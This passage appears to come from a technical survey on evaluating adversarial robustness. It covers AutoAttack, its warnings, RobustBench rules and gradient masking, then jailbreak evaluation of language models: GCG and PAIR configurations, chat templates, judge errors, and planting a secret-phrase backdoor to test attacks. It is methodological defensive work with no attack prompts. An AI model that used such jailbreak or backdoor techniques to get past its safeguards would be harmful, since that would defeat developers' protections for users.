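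An evaluator who claims that a defence is robust should be able to show that the attack finds planted examples, but someone who claims to have broken a defence does not need to, because anyone can verify the adversarial examples directly. The four stronger attacks that failed the test therefore still count as successful breaks. An attack can also fail because the test is too hard, so Zimmermann and colleagues say only that an attack that fails will "most likely" overestimate robustness.

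### Later use and language models

The test has since helped expose at least one more flawed evaluation. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) examined a defence that adds noise to copies of an image at several resolutions and combines predictions from several layers of the network. The original evaluation found only 60% of the planted examples. The defence had nevertheless appeared robust under AutoAttack, and its gradients produced recognisable pictures of the target class, which many people take as a sign of robustness.

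Zhang and colleagues then built a stronger attack in stages. The table gives the robust accuracy on 100 CIFAR-10 images after each stage.

| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| AutoAttack, as in the original evaluation | 61.8% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% |
| Adversarial examples computed on a copy that averages the layers' predictions | 32.6% |
| Gradients averaged over the defence's randomness (EoT) | 27.5% |
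| More steps, more random draws and a different loss | 11.3% |

Replacing the defence's rule for combining predictions, which masked the gradients, improved the attack more than any other single change. The planted-example test had shown that the original attack was too weak, but a person who understood the defence had to identify that rule. The paper gives no test score for the final attack, so the test casts doubt on the old result but doesn't support the new one.

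An earlier version of the same paper had the opposite fault. It reported a robust accuracy near zero, but Fort (2025), one of the defence's inventors, found that its perturbations exceeded the budget (*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*). The attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and each round allowed a new change of 8/255 from the previous round's output instead of from the original image, so the total change could reach 160/255. A planted-example test would not catch this unless it measured the distance independently, because an attack with a larger region to search finds planted examples more easily. Zhang and colleagues corrected the error and now recommend saving the adversarial examples to disk and checking them with a separate script.

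Adoption of the test seems to be limited. Carlini and Tramèr, two of its four inventors, are also among the seven researchers who used it on this defence, so the case is little evidence of use by outsiders. In April 2025, almost three years after its release, the official code from Zimmermann and colleagues had 18 stars and three forks on GitHub, which are rough measures of interest and reuse. One obstacle may be that the inventors expect researchers with unusual defences to write their own versions of the test. This takes effort, and the result can only weaken their claim of robustness if the attack fails the test.

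Language models raise further difficulties for this test. *Position* (2025) argues that their security problems are less clearly defined than those of classifiers and harder to evaluate. The basic principle still applies, as *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* showed by testing text attacks on GPT-2 problems that a brute-force search had already solved. For a chat model, an evaluator could plant a jailbreak by training the model to comply whenever a request contains a secret phrase, and then see whether an attack finds the phrase. Setting the difficulty would be the hard part. If nothing in the model's outputs or gradients leads towards the phrase, an attack can only guess, and even an excellent one would fail. If many similar phrases also work, random search may succeed. A useful test would therefore need a random-search baseline here too, as well as a reliable judge of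 whether the model has complied.

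## Running a standard attack suite and reading its warnings

Evaluators who do not want to configure an attack can run a standard suite with fixed settings. The usual choice for image classifiers is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein (2020) introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. They had found that even researchers who tried to follow the 2019 checklist could overestimate robustness, and attributed this to the lack of a procedure that works without tuning for each new defence. AutoAttack needs only the model, labelled images, a norm and a budget ε.

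### Four attacks with fixed settings

AutoAttack runs four attacks in this order:

1. APGD with cross-entropy: 100 steps from a single starting point.
2. Targeted APGD: 100 steps towards each of nine wrong classes, using a targeted form of the DLR loss.
3. Targeted FAB: 100 steps towards each of nine wrong classes, looking for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer.
4. Square Attack: 5,000 queries to the model, without gradients.

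The nine target classes are the wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so on that dataset the attacks try every wrong class.

APGD starts with a step size of 2ε, so a single step can carry a pixel from one edge of its allowed range to the other. Each move also includes a quarter of the previous one. At fixed checkpoints, the attack halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint and the best loss hasn't improved since. After halving, it continues from the best point so far. In a 100-step run, the checkpoints come at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, so the attack explores widely at first and then refines its best result.

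The targeted DLR loss for a true class y and a target class t is

$$-\frac{z_y-z_t}{z_{(1)}-\tfrac{1}{2}\left(z_{(3)}+z_{(4)}\right)},$$

where z stands for the logits and z₍ₖ₎ for the k-th highest. Like ordinary DLR, this loss does not depend on the scale of the logits. The formula needs at least four classes.

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues) describes a random search that changes square patches of the image at random positions. Unlike the other three attacks, it needs only the model's scores, so masked gradients do not affect it.

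Each attack runs only on the images on which all previous attacks failed, and an image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. The table shows why the combination matters by comparing robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under each attack alone and then under all four, for four defences that Croce and Hein tested.

| Defence | APGD, cross-entropy | Targeted APGD | Targeted FAB | Square Attack | All four |
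|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon et al. | 61.74% | 59.54% | 60.12% | 66.63% | 59.53% |
| Wang and Zhang | 59.09% | 33.61% | 31.19% | 64.22% | 29.35% |
| Pang et al. | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
| Xiao et al. (k-Winners-Take-All) | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |

On the adversarially trained model of Carmon and colleagues, adding the other three attacks to targeted APGD breaks only one more image out of 10,000. On the model of Wang and Zhang, the attacks succeed on partly different images, so combining them gives a robust accuracy about two percentage points below the lowest from any single attack. An evaluator who had run only APGD with cross-entropy on the defence of Pang and colleagues would have reported 89% robust accuracy for a model with no robustness. On k-Winners-Take-All, FAB found no adversarial examples and Square Attack found the most.

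Fixed settings prevent an evaluator from choosing too few steps or an unsuitable step size, and make results from different papers easier to compare. These benefits apply only to the original package, since other libraries' versions of APGD can behave differently.

Croce and Hein compared APGD with six configurations of PGD on 43 models. With cross-entropy loss, APGD did better than the best of the six on 32 models. Most of the models on which it did worse masked their gradients, and a constant step size of 2ε worked best on them. APGD's fixed settings are therefore least reliable on unusual defences. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for any new defence, not as the ultimate attack.

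### The first large test

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. Of these, 49 were deterministic, meaning they always give the same output for the same input. AutoAttack found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for 48 of the 49. The reduction exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models, and exceeded 30 points for eight of those. The largest reduction in the main results was for an MNIST model, whose robust accuracy fell from 64.25% to zero.

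The exception was a model for which AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than the published one. The original evaluation had used a variant of PGD with 180 restarts of 200 steps each, which takes far more computation. (The paper's introduction mentions two exceptions, but its abstract and results give one.)

Croce and Hein also ran nine tests on defences with random components, using a version of the suite that averages gradients over 20 draws. Robust accuracy fell in all nine tests, and by more than 10 points in seven of them.

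Nearly all the smaller reductions on deterministic models were below seven points. Some of the original papers used only part of the test set, so sampling error may explain some of a small difference. The large reductions are much stronger evidence that the original evaluations were wrong.

AutoAttack's figures are upper bounds on robust accuracy. For one MNIST model, a certificate guarantees a robust accuracy of at least 93.32%. AutoAttack measured 93.96%, so it overestimates that model's robustness by at most 0.64 percentage points. Most defences can't be checked this way because they have no such certificate.

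### What each warning means

AutoAttack has printed warnings since September 2021. The README of its GitHub repository, fra31's *auto-attack*, describes them as automatic checks for cases where the standard version may be unsuitable or insufficient.

| Warning | Trigger | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised defence | Repeated predictions on the same images differ | Find the source of the randomness, then use the version called "rand" |
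| Probabilities instead of logits | The outputs lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1 | Remove the final softmax, so that the model returns logits |
| Zero gradients | The gradient is exactly zero for at least one image | Find the component responsible and use BPDA or another adaptive attack |
| Optimisation at inference | The model computes gradients while making a prediction | Design an adaptive attack |
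| Too few classes | The DLR loss or the number of targets needs more classes than the model has | Use fewer targets or another loss |
| Square Attack improves the result | Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks | Run Square Attack with more queries and restarts, then try an adaptive attack |

Some of these warnings come from simple mistakes. For example, a model that applies softmax, the function that turns logits into probabilities, before returning its outputs can produce zero gradients through rounding. A bug can also cause a randomness warning. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) point out in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* that a PyTorch model accidentally left in training mode behaves like a random ensemble, because dropout keeps switching off random parts of the network. In that case, the fix is to switch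 the model to evaluation mode rather than change the attack.

The checks for randomness, probabilities, optimisation and the number of classes run before the attack and use only the first batch of images, which contains 250 images by default. The randomness check could therefore miss a model that behaves randomly only on certain inputs.

The number of images needed to exceed the 0.2-point threshold depends on the size of the test set. On 10,000 images, Square Attack triggers the warning only if it breaks more than 20 that survived the other attacks, but on 100 images, breaking one is enough. An evaluator who gets this warning on a small sample should repeat the test on more images before drawing a conclusion.

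Even on a full test set, the warning can be a false alarm. On the certified MNIST model, robust accuracy was 93.97% under Square Attack alone and 94.88% under the best gradient attack alone, so the warning would probably appear. Yet the certificate shows that the final figure is nearly exact, because Square Attack found adversarial examples that the other attacks missed and few others could exist.

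AutoAttack prints its warnings without stopping the run and reports a robust accuracy as usual. Its main function returns the perturbed images without the warnings, so a script that saves only these images keeps no record of them. Boytsov and colleagues call the randomness warning "easy-to-miss" and say they had used AutoAttack on randomised models without knowing that it could fail. Evaluators can avoid missing a warning by saving the log and making their script fail if the log contains an unexplained warning.

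Following the advice in a warning can also remove a safeguard. The "rand" version consists only of APGD with two losses, so it omits Square Attack and can never print the warning that depends on it. In their tests of randomised defences, Croce and Hein used a modified Square Attack that averaged the loss over 20 predictions. It did much worse than APGD, leaving one defence with 78.6% accuracy where APGD left it with 48.8%. Omitting Square Attack would have made little difference on those defences, but it could matter more for a randomised defence that also masks its gradients.

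### RobustBench's admission rules

Where AutoAttack prints a warning, the RobustBench leaderboard can refuse the model. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, set three conditions for entry:

- The model must in general have non-zero gradients. Otherwise gradient attacks do not work, and replacements such as BPDA are hard to standardise.
- Its predictions must be deterministic. Randomness adds noise to the gradients, and averaging does not always solve the problem. It also changes what robust accuracy means, because the answer for one input can vary between runs.
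- It must not run an optimisation loop while making a prediction, because computing gradients through the loop is difficult or very expensive.

These rules turn advice about what makes an evaluation unreliable into conditions that a program can largely test, but they also exclude some defences that may work from the leaderboard. Croce and colleagues accept that randomness can improve robustness and support certificates, and that their rules could discourage research in these directions. They say they will relax the rules if someone develops a reliable standard test for the excluded models.

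New entries also need a public paper, and their developers must share the trained model with the maintainers, who run AutoAttack themselves. The maintainers may temporarily list a model without this step, but they mark its result as unverified.

Even when a model satisfies all three rules, AutoAttack can overestimate its robustness. One example is k-Winners-Take-All, whose inventors had reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack reduced this to 18.5%, and more than ten points of the reduction came from Square Attack, after the gradient attacks had finished. When the maintainers gave Square Attack 30 random restarts instead of one, accuracy fell to 7.4%. This led them to add the Square Attack warning to AutoAttack. They also added a leaderboard column that marks potentially unreliable results.

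RobustBench also accepts attacks from outsiders. If another attack reduces a model's robust accuracy further than AutoAttack does, the leaderboard shows the lower figure as the best known. For the top three CIFAR-10 models in an early version, these extra attacks lowered the figures by only 0.01 to 0.06 points. That is reassuring for models trained in the standard way, but these attacks were also general-purpose. A defence with an unusual component needs an attack designed specifically against it, and the leaderboard cannot guarantee that anyone will design one.

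### How reproducible the scores are

The maintainers fixed PyTorch at version 1.7.1 and torchvision at 0.8.2. They had noticed that the same ImageNet model's accuracy on unattacked images could change by up to 0.16 percentage points between versions, or eight of 5,000 images. They suspect the cause is small differences in how the libraries resize and prepare images.

AutoAttack is partly random because it uses random starting points and Square Attack searches at random. Croce and colleagues evaluated each of four models with four random seeds.

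| Dataset and norm | Robust accuracy | Standard deviation over four seeds | Time on one V100 graphics card |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 62.82% | 0.016 | 11.8 hours |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 78.80% | 0.000 | 15.1 hours |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 28.84% | 0.018 | 6.6 hours |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 25.31% | 0.010 | 1.6 hours |

The variation is tiny, so one run is enough to reproduce a score on models like these. A reproducible score can still be inaccurate, however, because an attack that fails due to masked gradients will fail in much the same way every time. The four seeds also vary only the attack. Each model was trained once, so the table does not show how much retraining would change its score.

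### A front end that hides gradients

Boytsov and colleagues built models that defeat AutoAttack's gradient attacks without any of the usual sources of gradient masking. They placed a small denoising network in front of an ordinary classifier and trained only this front end on adversarial examples, using a very low learning rate and at most one pass over the data. The front end is fully differentiable and has a skip connection, which carries the input directly to the output and normally helps gradients flow. The front end barely changes the image, so the classifier keeps its accuracy.

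They then combined three such models into an ensemble that picks one at random for every prediction. The table gives accuracy on 500 CIFAR-10 images for a ResNet-18 classifier. The AutoAttack row covers only the gradient attacks for the single model, but includes gradient averaging and Square Attack for the ensemble.

| Attack | Single model | Random ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 91% |
| PGD, 50 steps and five restarts | 88% | 89% |
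| AutoAttack components | 75% | 70% |
| Square Attack alone | 1% | 74% |
| PGD that bypasses the front end | 0% | 3% |

Square Attack exposes the single model immediately but fails against the ensemble. The attack has to compare the model's scores before and after each change to the input, and the random choice of model probably hides the effect of that change. Averaging gradients deals with the randomness but doesn't remove the gradient masking.

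The successful attack is a simple form of BPDA that treats the front end as the identity function when computing gradients. Anyone who knew the architecture could try this, and it needs only ten steps.

The gap grew when the researchers started from classifiers with some adversarial training, at a budget of 2/255. The ensemble's accuracy was 90.8% under the AutoAttack components and 18.2% under an attack computed on the classifier alone. The best CIFAR-10 model they listed from RobustBench had an accuracy of 71.1%. With 500 images, the 99% margins on the ensemble's two accuracies are 2.5 and 3.6 points, so sampling error cannot explain the difference between them.

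AutoAttack failed when masking and randomness occurred together, but not when randomness occurred alone. Boytsov and colleagues also built random ensembles from three different architectures without a front end. Ordinary PGD left these ensembles with 64% to 67% accuracy, while AutoAttack reduced them to between 29% and 47%, slightly below the average accuracy of their members under PGD.

RobustBench's rules exclude the random ensemble. They allow the single model with the partly trained classifier, but the leaderboard would flag it because Square Attack reduces its accuracy from 92.4% to 41.0%. The flag matters because accuracy fell much further, to 15.2%, when the researchers attacked the classifier alone.

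Someone using AutoAttack outside the leaderboard has less protection. A user who follows the randomness warning switches to "rand", which omits Square Attack. When Boytsov and colleagues added Square Attack back for the ensemble, accuracy fell only from 92.4% to 90.8%. This 1.6-point drop exceeds the 0.2-point threshold, but it is only eight images and does not suggest that the true accuracy is below 20%.

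The budget test from the 2019 checklist gives a clearer sign. The accuracy of the models with front ends fell slowly as ε increased and stayed above zero even at ε = 1, where an attacker can replace the whole image. An evaluator of a randomised model should therefore add Square Attack and a few large budgets to the "rand" run. If either result looks wrong, the next step is to attack the model with each preprocessing component removed.

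### Diffusion purification and random outputs

Diffusion purification is a defence that adds noise to an image, uses a generative model to remove the noise in many small steps, and passes the result to a classifier. This process is meant to remove the adversarial perturbation along with the noise. The defence is random, and its gradients require a lot of computation because the chain of steps is long.

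An attack on a purification defence needs the gradient through the entire chain of steps. Storing the intermediate values for every step takes a lot of memory, so an evaluator may approximate the gradient or leave out the purification. The attack may then follow the wrong direction, and the resulting high robust accuracy is not evidence that the defence works. To check the gradient, the evaluator can fix the random noise, change the image slightly and compare the actual change in the loss with the change predicted from the gradient. If they disagree, the evaluator should repair the gradient before running any suite.

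The attack also has to average over the random noise with EoT. The "rand" version uses 20 draws, but no fixed number suits every defence. An evaluator can double the number of draws and see whether robust accuracy falls, as the 2019 checklist recommends for the number of steps.

AutoAttack can also miscount successes against random models. It decides whether an image is adversarial from a single prediction, although the next prediction for the same image may be different. Buntender published a modified version of the code, *AutoAttackFix*, to accompany a 2025 conference paper on diffusion purification.

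AutoAttack can make a randomised model look less robust than it is, because it counts an image as broken if any of its attacks succeeds. Suppose two attacks each produce an image that fools the model on 20% of random draws. If AutoAttack tests each image once, the chance that at least one test succeeds is 1 − 0.8² = 36%. The measured robust accuracy on such images would be 64%, although an attacker with one attempt would fail 80% of the time. An attacker who can keep trying will eventually succeed, so a report on a randomised defence has to state how many attempts the threat model allows.

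The same rule can also weaken the evaluation. When an attack succeeds by luck, AutoAttack does not pass the image to the next attack, which might have found a perturbation that works on nearly every draw. In *Fixed evaluation of models with random defenses*, which GitHub lists as open, Buntender proposed adding repeated predictions to the official code. fra31's *auto-attack* repository had last received new code in May 2024, according to a record synchronised in September 2025. The official version may therefore not include the change, but evaluators of random defences can save the perturbed images and classify each of them many times.

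### Whether the attacks are too easy to detect

Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2021) argue in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* that AutoAttack at the usual budget of 8/255 changes images so strongly that a simple detector would stop it in practice.

Their detector uses a Fourier transform to separate an image or a network's internal features into coarse and fine patterns. A standard classifier, such as a random forest, then learns to recognise attacked images from the strength of these patterns. The researchers attacked an undefended network and counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the network and escaped detection. A random forest using the network's internal features cut AutoAttack's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 100% to 0.33%. Two minimum-norm attacks, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, still succeeded 47% and 41% of the time.

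Lorenz and colleagues obtained similar results with smaller budgets, and AutoAttack became easier to detect on larger images. With only the images as input, the detector missed 11% of AutoAttack's perturbations on ImageNet pictures scaled to 32 pixels and about 4% at 64 pixels. They conclude that results on CIFAR-10 may not carry over to practical applications.

The difference between the attacks partly reflects their goals. On an undefended network, a minimum-norm attack needs only a tiny change, while APGD only keeps the change within the budget and does not minimize it. Adversarially trained networks, which dominate RobustBench, generally require larger changes. The experiment included no such networks, so it does not show whether minimum-norm attacks would remain hard to detect on them.

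The detection rates for the minimum-norm attacks are also close to chance, which mainly shows that this detector does not recognise small perturbations. More importantly, none of the attacks tried to avoid the detector. The detector of Yang and colleagues had also looked effective until Zimmermann and colleagues designed an attack to fool it. A detector's success against standard AutoAttack is therefore weak evidence that it would stop an attacker who knew about it.

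The position of RobustBench's maintainers is compatible with part of the criticism. Croce and colleagues use established budgets, chosen so that a perturbation should not change an image's true label. They describe robustness to such perturbations as necessary but not sufficient, and warn that a good score does not guarantee safety in a real deployment. The leaderboard measures whether an adversarial example exists within the budget, even if another component might detect it. Lorenz and colleagues reasonably argue against using the score to predict practical security, but their results do not show that AutoAttack measures robust accuracy incorrectly.

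### Comparing leaderboard entries in 2026

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the RobustBench leaderboards for adversarial perturbations listed 186 robust models in July 2026. The newest dated from 2024. The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ perturbations had risen from 66.56% in the early version of the leaderboard to 75.28%.

Bunzel aims to show how much ordinary accuracy models lose when they are made robust. RobustBench lists each model's accuracy without an attack, but not the accuracy of a similar network without adversarial training. The table shows the most robust model in each category. The last column gives the category's average loss of ordinary accuracy, using only robust models for which Bunzel found a published figure for exactly the same architecture.

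| Category | Models | Best robust accuracy | Ordinary accuracy of that model | Average loss, same architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 75.28% | 93.60% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 87.28% | 95.51% | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 8.5 points |

Only 90 models have such an exact match. For another 94, Bunzel uses the accuracy of a related architecture as the baseline, and at least one of these comparisons appears to be wrong. He puts the best CIFAR-100 model 20.21 points below its baseline, which implies a baseline of 95.34%. He gives that figure for the related network on CIFAR-10, a much easier dataset. The loss would be less than six points against the 80.75% he lists for another related network on CIFAR-100. The exact matches are safer, but they also combine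 figures from different training procedures.

The leaderboard also cannot show which training method is best. Pan and Yao (2026) note in *FastAT Benchmark* that the leaderboard's entries use different architectures and training schedules, and that leading models increasingly rely on hundreds of millions of synthetic images. A higher score may therefore come from a larger network or more data.

Pan and Yao compared more than 20 methods, mostly fast forms of adversarial training, using one architecture per dataset, the same schedule and no extra data. They trained each network three times and tested it with PGD and AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, PGD-based adversarial training reached 44.3% accuracy under AutoAttack. Averaging the network's weights during training raised this to 50.5%. LIET, which needs little more than a third of the training time, reached 50.0%. The networks were too small for these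 results to re-rank the leaderboard, but they show that a secondary training choice can raise accuracy under attack by six points.

The repeated training runs also help in interpreting RobustBench's four-seed test. Some methods varied by only 0.1 or 0.2 points between runs, but a fast method called FGSM-RS had a standard deviation of 5.3 points under AutoAttack. A one-point difference between two leaderboard entries, each trained once, may therefore be weak evidence of a difference between their methods.

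The choice of attack also changed the ranking. SSAT, another fast method, had a robust accuracy of 51.5% under 50 steps of PGD, compared with 46.3% for PGD-based training. Under AutoAttack, SSAT's accuracy fell to 38.3%, while that of PGD-based training fell only to 44.3%.

The most extreme case was a method called ELLE, which averaged 50.7% under ten-step PGD and 32.5% under AutoAttack, with standard deviations of 3.5 and 25.3 points. At least one of its three networks must therefore have scored below 18% under AutoAttack, although all three scored above 45% under PGD. Pan and Yao had used accuracy under ten-step PGD to choose which saved version of each network to test, which can favour versions with masked gradients. Choosing with targeted APGD on a few hundred held-out images would reduce this risk and take far less computation than the full suite.

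## Finding configuration errors in jailbreak evaluations of language models

No attack suite for language models is as widely accepted as AutoAttack is for image classifiers. AutoAttack can use fixed settings because researchers agree on the budget ε and anyone can see whether a label is wrong. Jailbreak evaluations have no agreed budget. Beyer and colleagues note that researchers instead rank models by how often existing attacks break them or how many iterations this takes, while *SoK* measures the tokens and elapsed time an attack uses.

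Because the input consists of discrete tokens, an attack may also find sequences that no user could type. The model usually samples its replies at random, so it may refuse a request once and answer it the next time. The judge that scores each reply can be wrong. These complications add settings that an evaluator can get wrong, often without any error message.

### Choosing the test requests

Most public sets of harmful requests contain 100 to 500 items, and many researchers use only part of one. Beyer and colleagues found evaluations with as few as 40 requests, often with little or no explanation of how the researchers had chosen them. Anyone comparing a new attack with such a result has to rerun the old attack.

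Small sets also make it hard to tell good models apart. OpenAI reported that its reasoning model o1 was harder to jailbreak and less likely to refuse harmless requests than existing models. Beyer and colleagues tested this claim on the public data for o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the two models were equally good.

| Test | o1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | p-value |
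|---|---|---|---|
| Withstands jailbreaks, automatic judge (313 requests) | 87.5% | 78.9% | 0.004 |
| Withstands jailbreaks, after human checks | 92% | 90% | 0.38 |
| Answers harmless requests (250 requests) | 92.8% | 88.8% | 0.12 |

Only the first difference is statistically significant, and it nearly disappears after human checks because the judge had underrated Claude by 11.1 points and o1 by 4.5. Beyer and colleagues still consider OpenAI's conclusion sound, since it also rests on larger internal test sets. Their analysis is approximate because they read some of the counts off a chart and their test doesn't account for both models answering the same requests. A paired test, which uses the requests on which only one model failed, could detect smaller differences.

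AdvBench, a widely used set of test requests, includes questions about drugs that are illegal only in some countries. A model that answers them may be following its developer's rules, so Beyer and colleagues recommend using only requests that nearly all developers would want refused. They also want every evaluation of a defence to include harmless requests that look dangerous, such as how to stab a balloon. Otherwise, a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score.

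### Templates, tokens and the attack's target

Before a chat model receives the user's text, software wraps it in a chat template, which marks where each turn starts and ends and often adds a system message with general instructions. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG, a suffix search developed by Zou and colleagues, against Llama 3.1 8B on 100 requests, changing one detail at a time. They counted an attack as successful if any prompt it tried in 250 steps worked.

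| Change | ASR |
|---|---|
| None (Meta's recommended template, strict token filter, 16-bit weights) | 77% |
| Default template from the Hugging Face library | 85% |
| Token filter from nanoGCG, a common implementation | 78% |
| Non-ASCII characters allowed | 73% |
| Weights stored with 8 bits | 71% |
| No system message | 47% |

Leaving out the system message was the only change that had a clear effect. With 100 requests, the standard error of the difference between two independent runs is about six points, so chance could explain any of the other changes. Beyer and colleagues emphasise the 14-point difference between 71% and 85%, but those runs differ in both template and number format, and they are the lowest and highest of five.

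Omitting a single invisible token made a much clearer difference. Llama 2 almost always starts its replies with a token that stands for a space, but the tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, does not add this token to the opening phrase that GCG tries to elicit. If an evaluator forgets to insert it, the attack has to stop the model from producing it. On 100 requests, ASR was 91% with the token and 63% without it. The mistake is hard to notice because the space usually disappears when software turns the reply back into text. Beyer and colleagues therefore advise comparing the model's replies with the target phrase token by token.

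The target phrase itself can also bias the result. Nearly all standard targets begin with the same expression of agreement, which some models rarely use. Beyer and colleagues measured the probability that 25 models assigned to such an opening when asked for a harmless blog post. Several models with extra safety training assigned it an extremely low probability, probably because similar phrases had appeared in that training. These models can look robust to GCG partly because they would word their agreement differently. R2D2, a model trained to resist GCG, also resists other attacks that use the standard targets but remains vulnerable to PAIR, in which a second language model repeatedly rewrites the request.

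Attacks also have settings of their own, and results from one configuration can misrepresent the whole method. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, ran PAIR against Mistral-7B with three instruction templates and one to three rounds of rewriting. The best of the nine configurations had an ASR of 69%, while the average was 39.7%. They propose reporting the relative gap between the two:

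$$\text{variant sensitivity}=\frac{\text{best ASR}-\text{mean ASR}}{\text{best ASR}}=\frac{69-39.7}{69}\approx 0.42 .$$

They also propose union coverage, the share of requests that at least one configuration breaks. With three rounds of rewriting, the three templates together broke 88% of requests. For another attack, which teaches the model a cipher, the best of 36 configurations broke 81% of requests, and all 36 together broke 100%.

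A program can compute both measures from saved results. But union coverage combines the benefits of varied configurations and extra attempts, and Maple and colleagues did not separate the two. Repeating the best configuration the same number of times would show how much the variety adds.

### Generating the replies

Many evaluators use greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token. This makes results easier to repeat, but deployed chatbots usually sample their replies, so a model that refuses under greedy decoding may sometimes comply once deployed. Nguyen and colleagues obtained harmful replies by repeating unmodified requests at a temperature of 0.8, the default level of randomness in Ollama, a program for running models locally. An evaluator should therefore sample several replies with the deployed settings and judge each one.

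Attacks also differ in how many replies are tested. Researchers often test only GCG's final prompt, while PAIR and similar methods can test many candidates along the way. Beyer and colleagues want reports to separate single-trial from many-trial results.

The length of the replies can also change the outcome. A model may begin by agreeing and then refuse, so a judge that sees only the first part may count a failed attack as a success. A length limit can also cut off harmful content that comes later. Beyer and colleagues recommend judging the whole reply, up to the model's end-of-turn token.

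### How judge errors change the result

Beyer and colleagues compared two common judges on 5.27 million replies from 25 models under ten attacks. One was the classifier from HarmBench, a standard benchmark, and the other was a small model trained for StrongREJECT, which has a stricter definition of success. The HarmBench judge gave higher attack success rates (ASRs), but the gap varied, reaching 25 points for some attacks and 24 for some models. The choice of judge can therefore change how attacks or models rank, as well as their overall ASRs.

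Which judge is stricter sometimes depends on the attack. Nguyen and colleagues used two judges on 150 cases of DeepInception, the attack that uses a science-fiction story. A trained classifier labelled none of them successful, while the language model Qwen3-30B labelled 56 successful. For translated requests, the classifier labelled 94 attacks successful and Qwen3-30B labelled four.

A simple calculation shows how a judge's mistakes affect ASR. Suppose an attack really succeeds in 10% of attempts. The judge recognises 90% of real successes (its sensitivity) and wrongly counts 5% of failures as successes (its false-positive rate). In 1,000 attempts, it correctly counts 90 of the 100 successes and wrongly counts 45 of the 900 failures. The measured ASR is

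$$0.10\times0.90+0.90\times0.05=0.135 ,$$

or 13.5%, and a third of the reported successes are false. The judge is wrong about successes more often than about failures, but the ASR is still too high because failures are nine times as common.

If m is the measured ASR, s the sensitivity and f the false-positive rate, an evaluator can recover the true rate:

$$\frac{m-f}{s-f}=\frac{0.135-0.05}{0.90-0.05}=0.10 .$$

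*A Coin Flip for Safety*, a 2026 audit of judges, corrects the ASR more simply, by multiplying it by the share of reported successes that are real. This gives 9% in this example, because it does not add back the successes that the judge missed.

False positives matter more when an attack gets many attempts. If each request gets 20 attempts and a single flagged reply counts as a success, a judge with a 5% false-positive rate would produce an ASR of about 64% for a model that never complied, assuming the judge's mistakes are independent. In practice, the judge may repeat the same mistake on similar replies, which would make the inflation smaller.

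### Why published judge accuracy may not carry over

Published estimates of judge accuracy differ widely. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six judges on two sets of human-labelled replies. The best was JADES, which breaks a request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each. It agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of replies in one set and 95.2% in the other, with false-positive rates of 5.8% and 3.9%.

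The second set came from *JailMeter* (2026), which introduced another judge and reported that it was 97.27% accurate on this set. In Mu's test, JailMeter scored below JADES on the same set. Mu used the same model for every judge that needs a general language model, so JailMeter's original result may have depended partly on which model the judge used.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much worse results. It collected human labels for 6,642 replies from four models under five attacks and tested four judges on a balanced selection. On average, the judges did only slightly better than guessing. However, the human reviewers saw only replies that StrongREJECT had already flagged as harmful. This excluded the plain refusals that judges recognise easily and raised the share of replies that at least one judge was likely to get wrong. The result therefore doesn't mean that judges are wrong about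 half of all replies.

The paper does show how unreliable a reported success can be. By its counts, people considered 5,205 of the flagged replies harmless and 1,437 harmful, although the printed percentages are reversed. False positives most affected Best-of-N, an attack that tries up to 10,000 slightly altered copies of a request. In one comparison, it had the highest attack success rate before the correction for false positives and the lowest after it.

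Even an ensemble of judges can have high error rates. The ensemble in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) missed 16.4% of harmful replies and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones. At that false-positive rate, a completely safe model would appear to fail more than a third of the time.

An evaluator therefore has to measure a judge's errors on replies from the attack and model under test. The human-labelled sample should include replies that the judge rejected, because a sample of only accepted replies cannot show how many successful attacks the judge missed. A small sample leaves the error rates very uncertain. If the judge wrongly flags five of 100 failed attacks, the 95% confidence interval for its false-positive rate runs from about 1.6% to 11.3%. In the worked example, the true ASR could then be anywhere from about 3% to 13%, even if the evaluator knew the judge's sensitivity exactly.

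Judges also sometimes refuse to give a verdict. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), this happened 240 times, and a second judge classified 167 of the unjudged replies as successful attacks. Code that treats a missing verdict as a failed attack would make the model look safer than it is.

### What AdversariaLLM prevents and what it records

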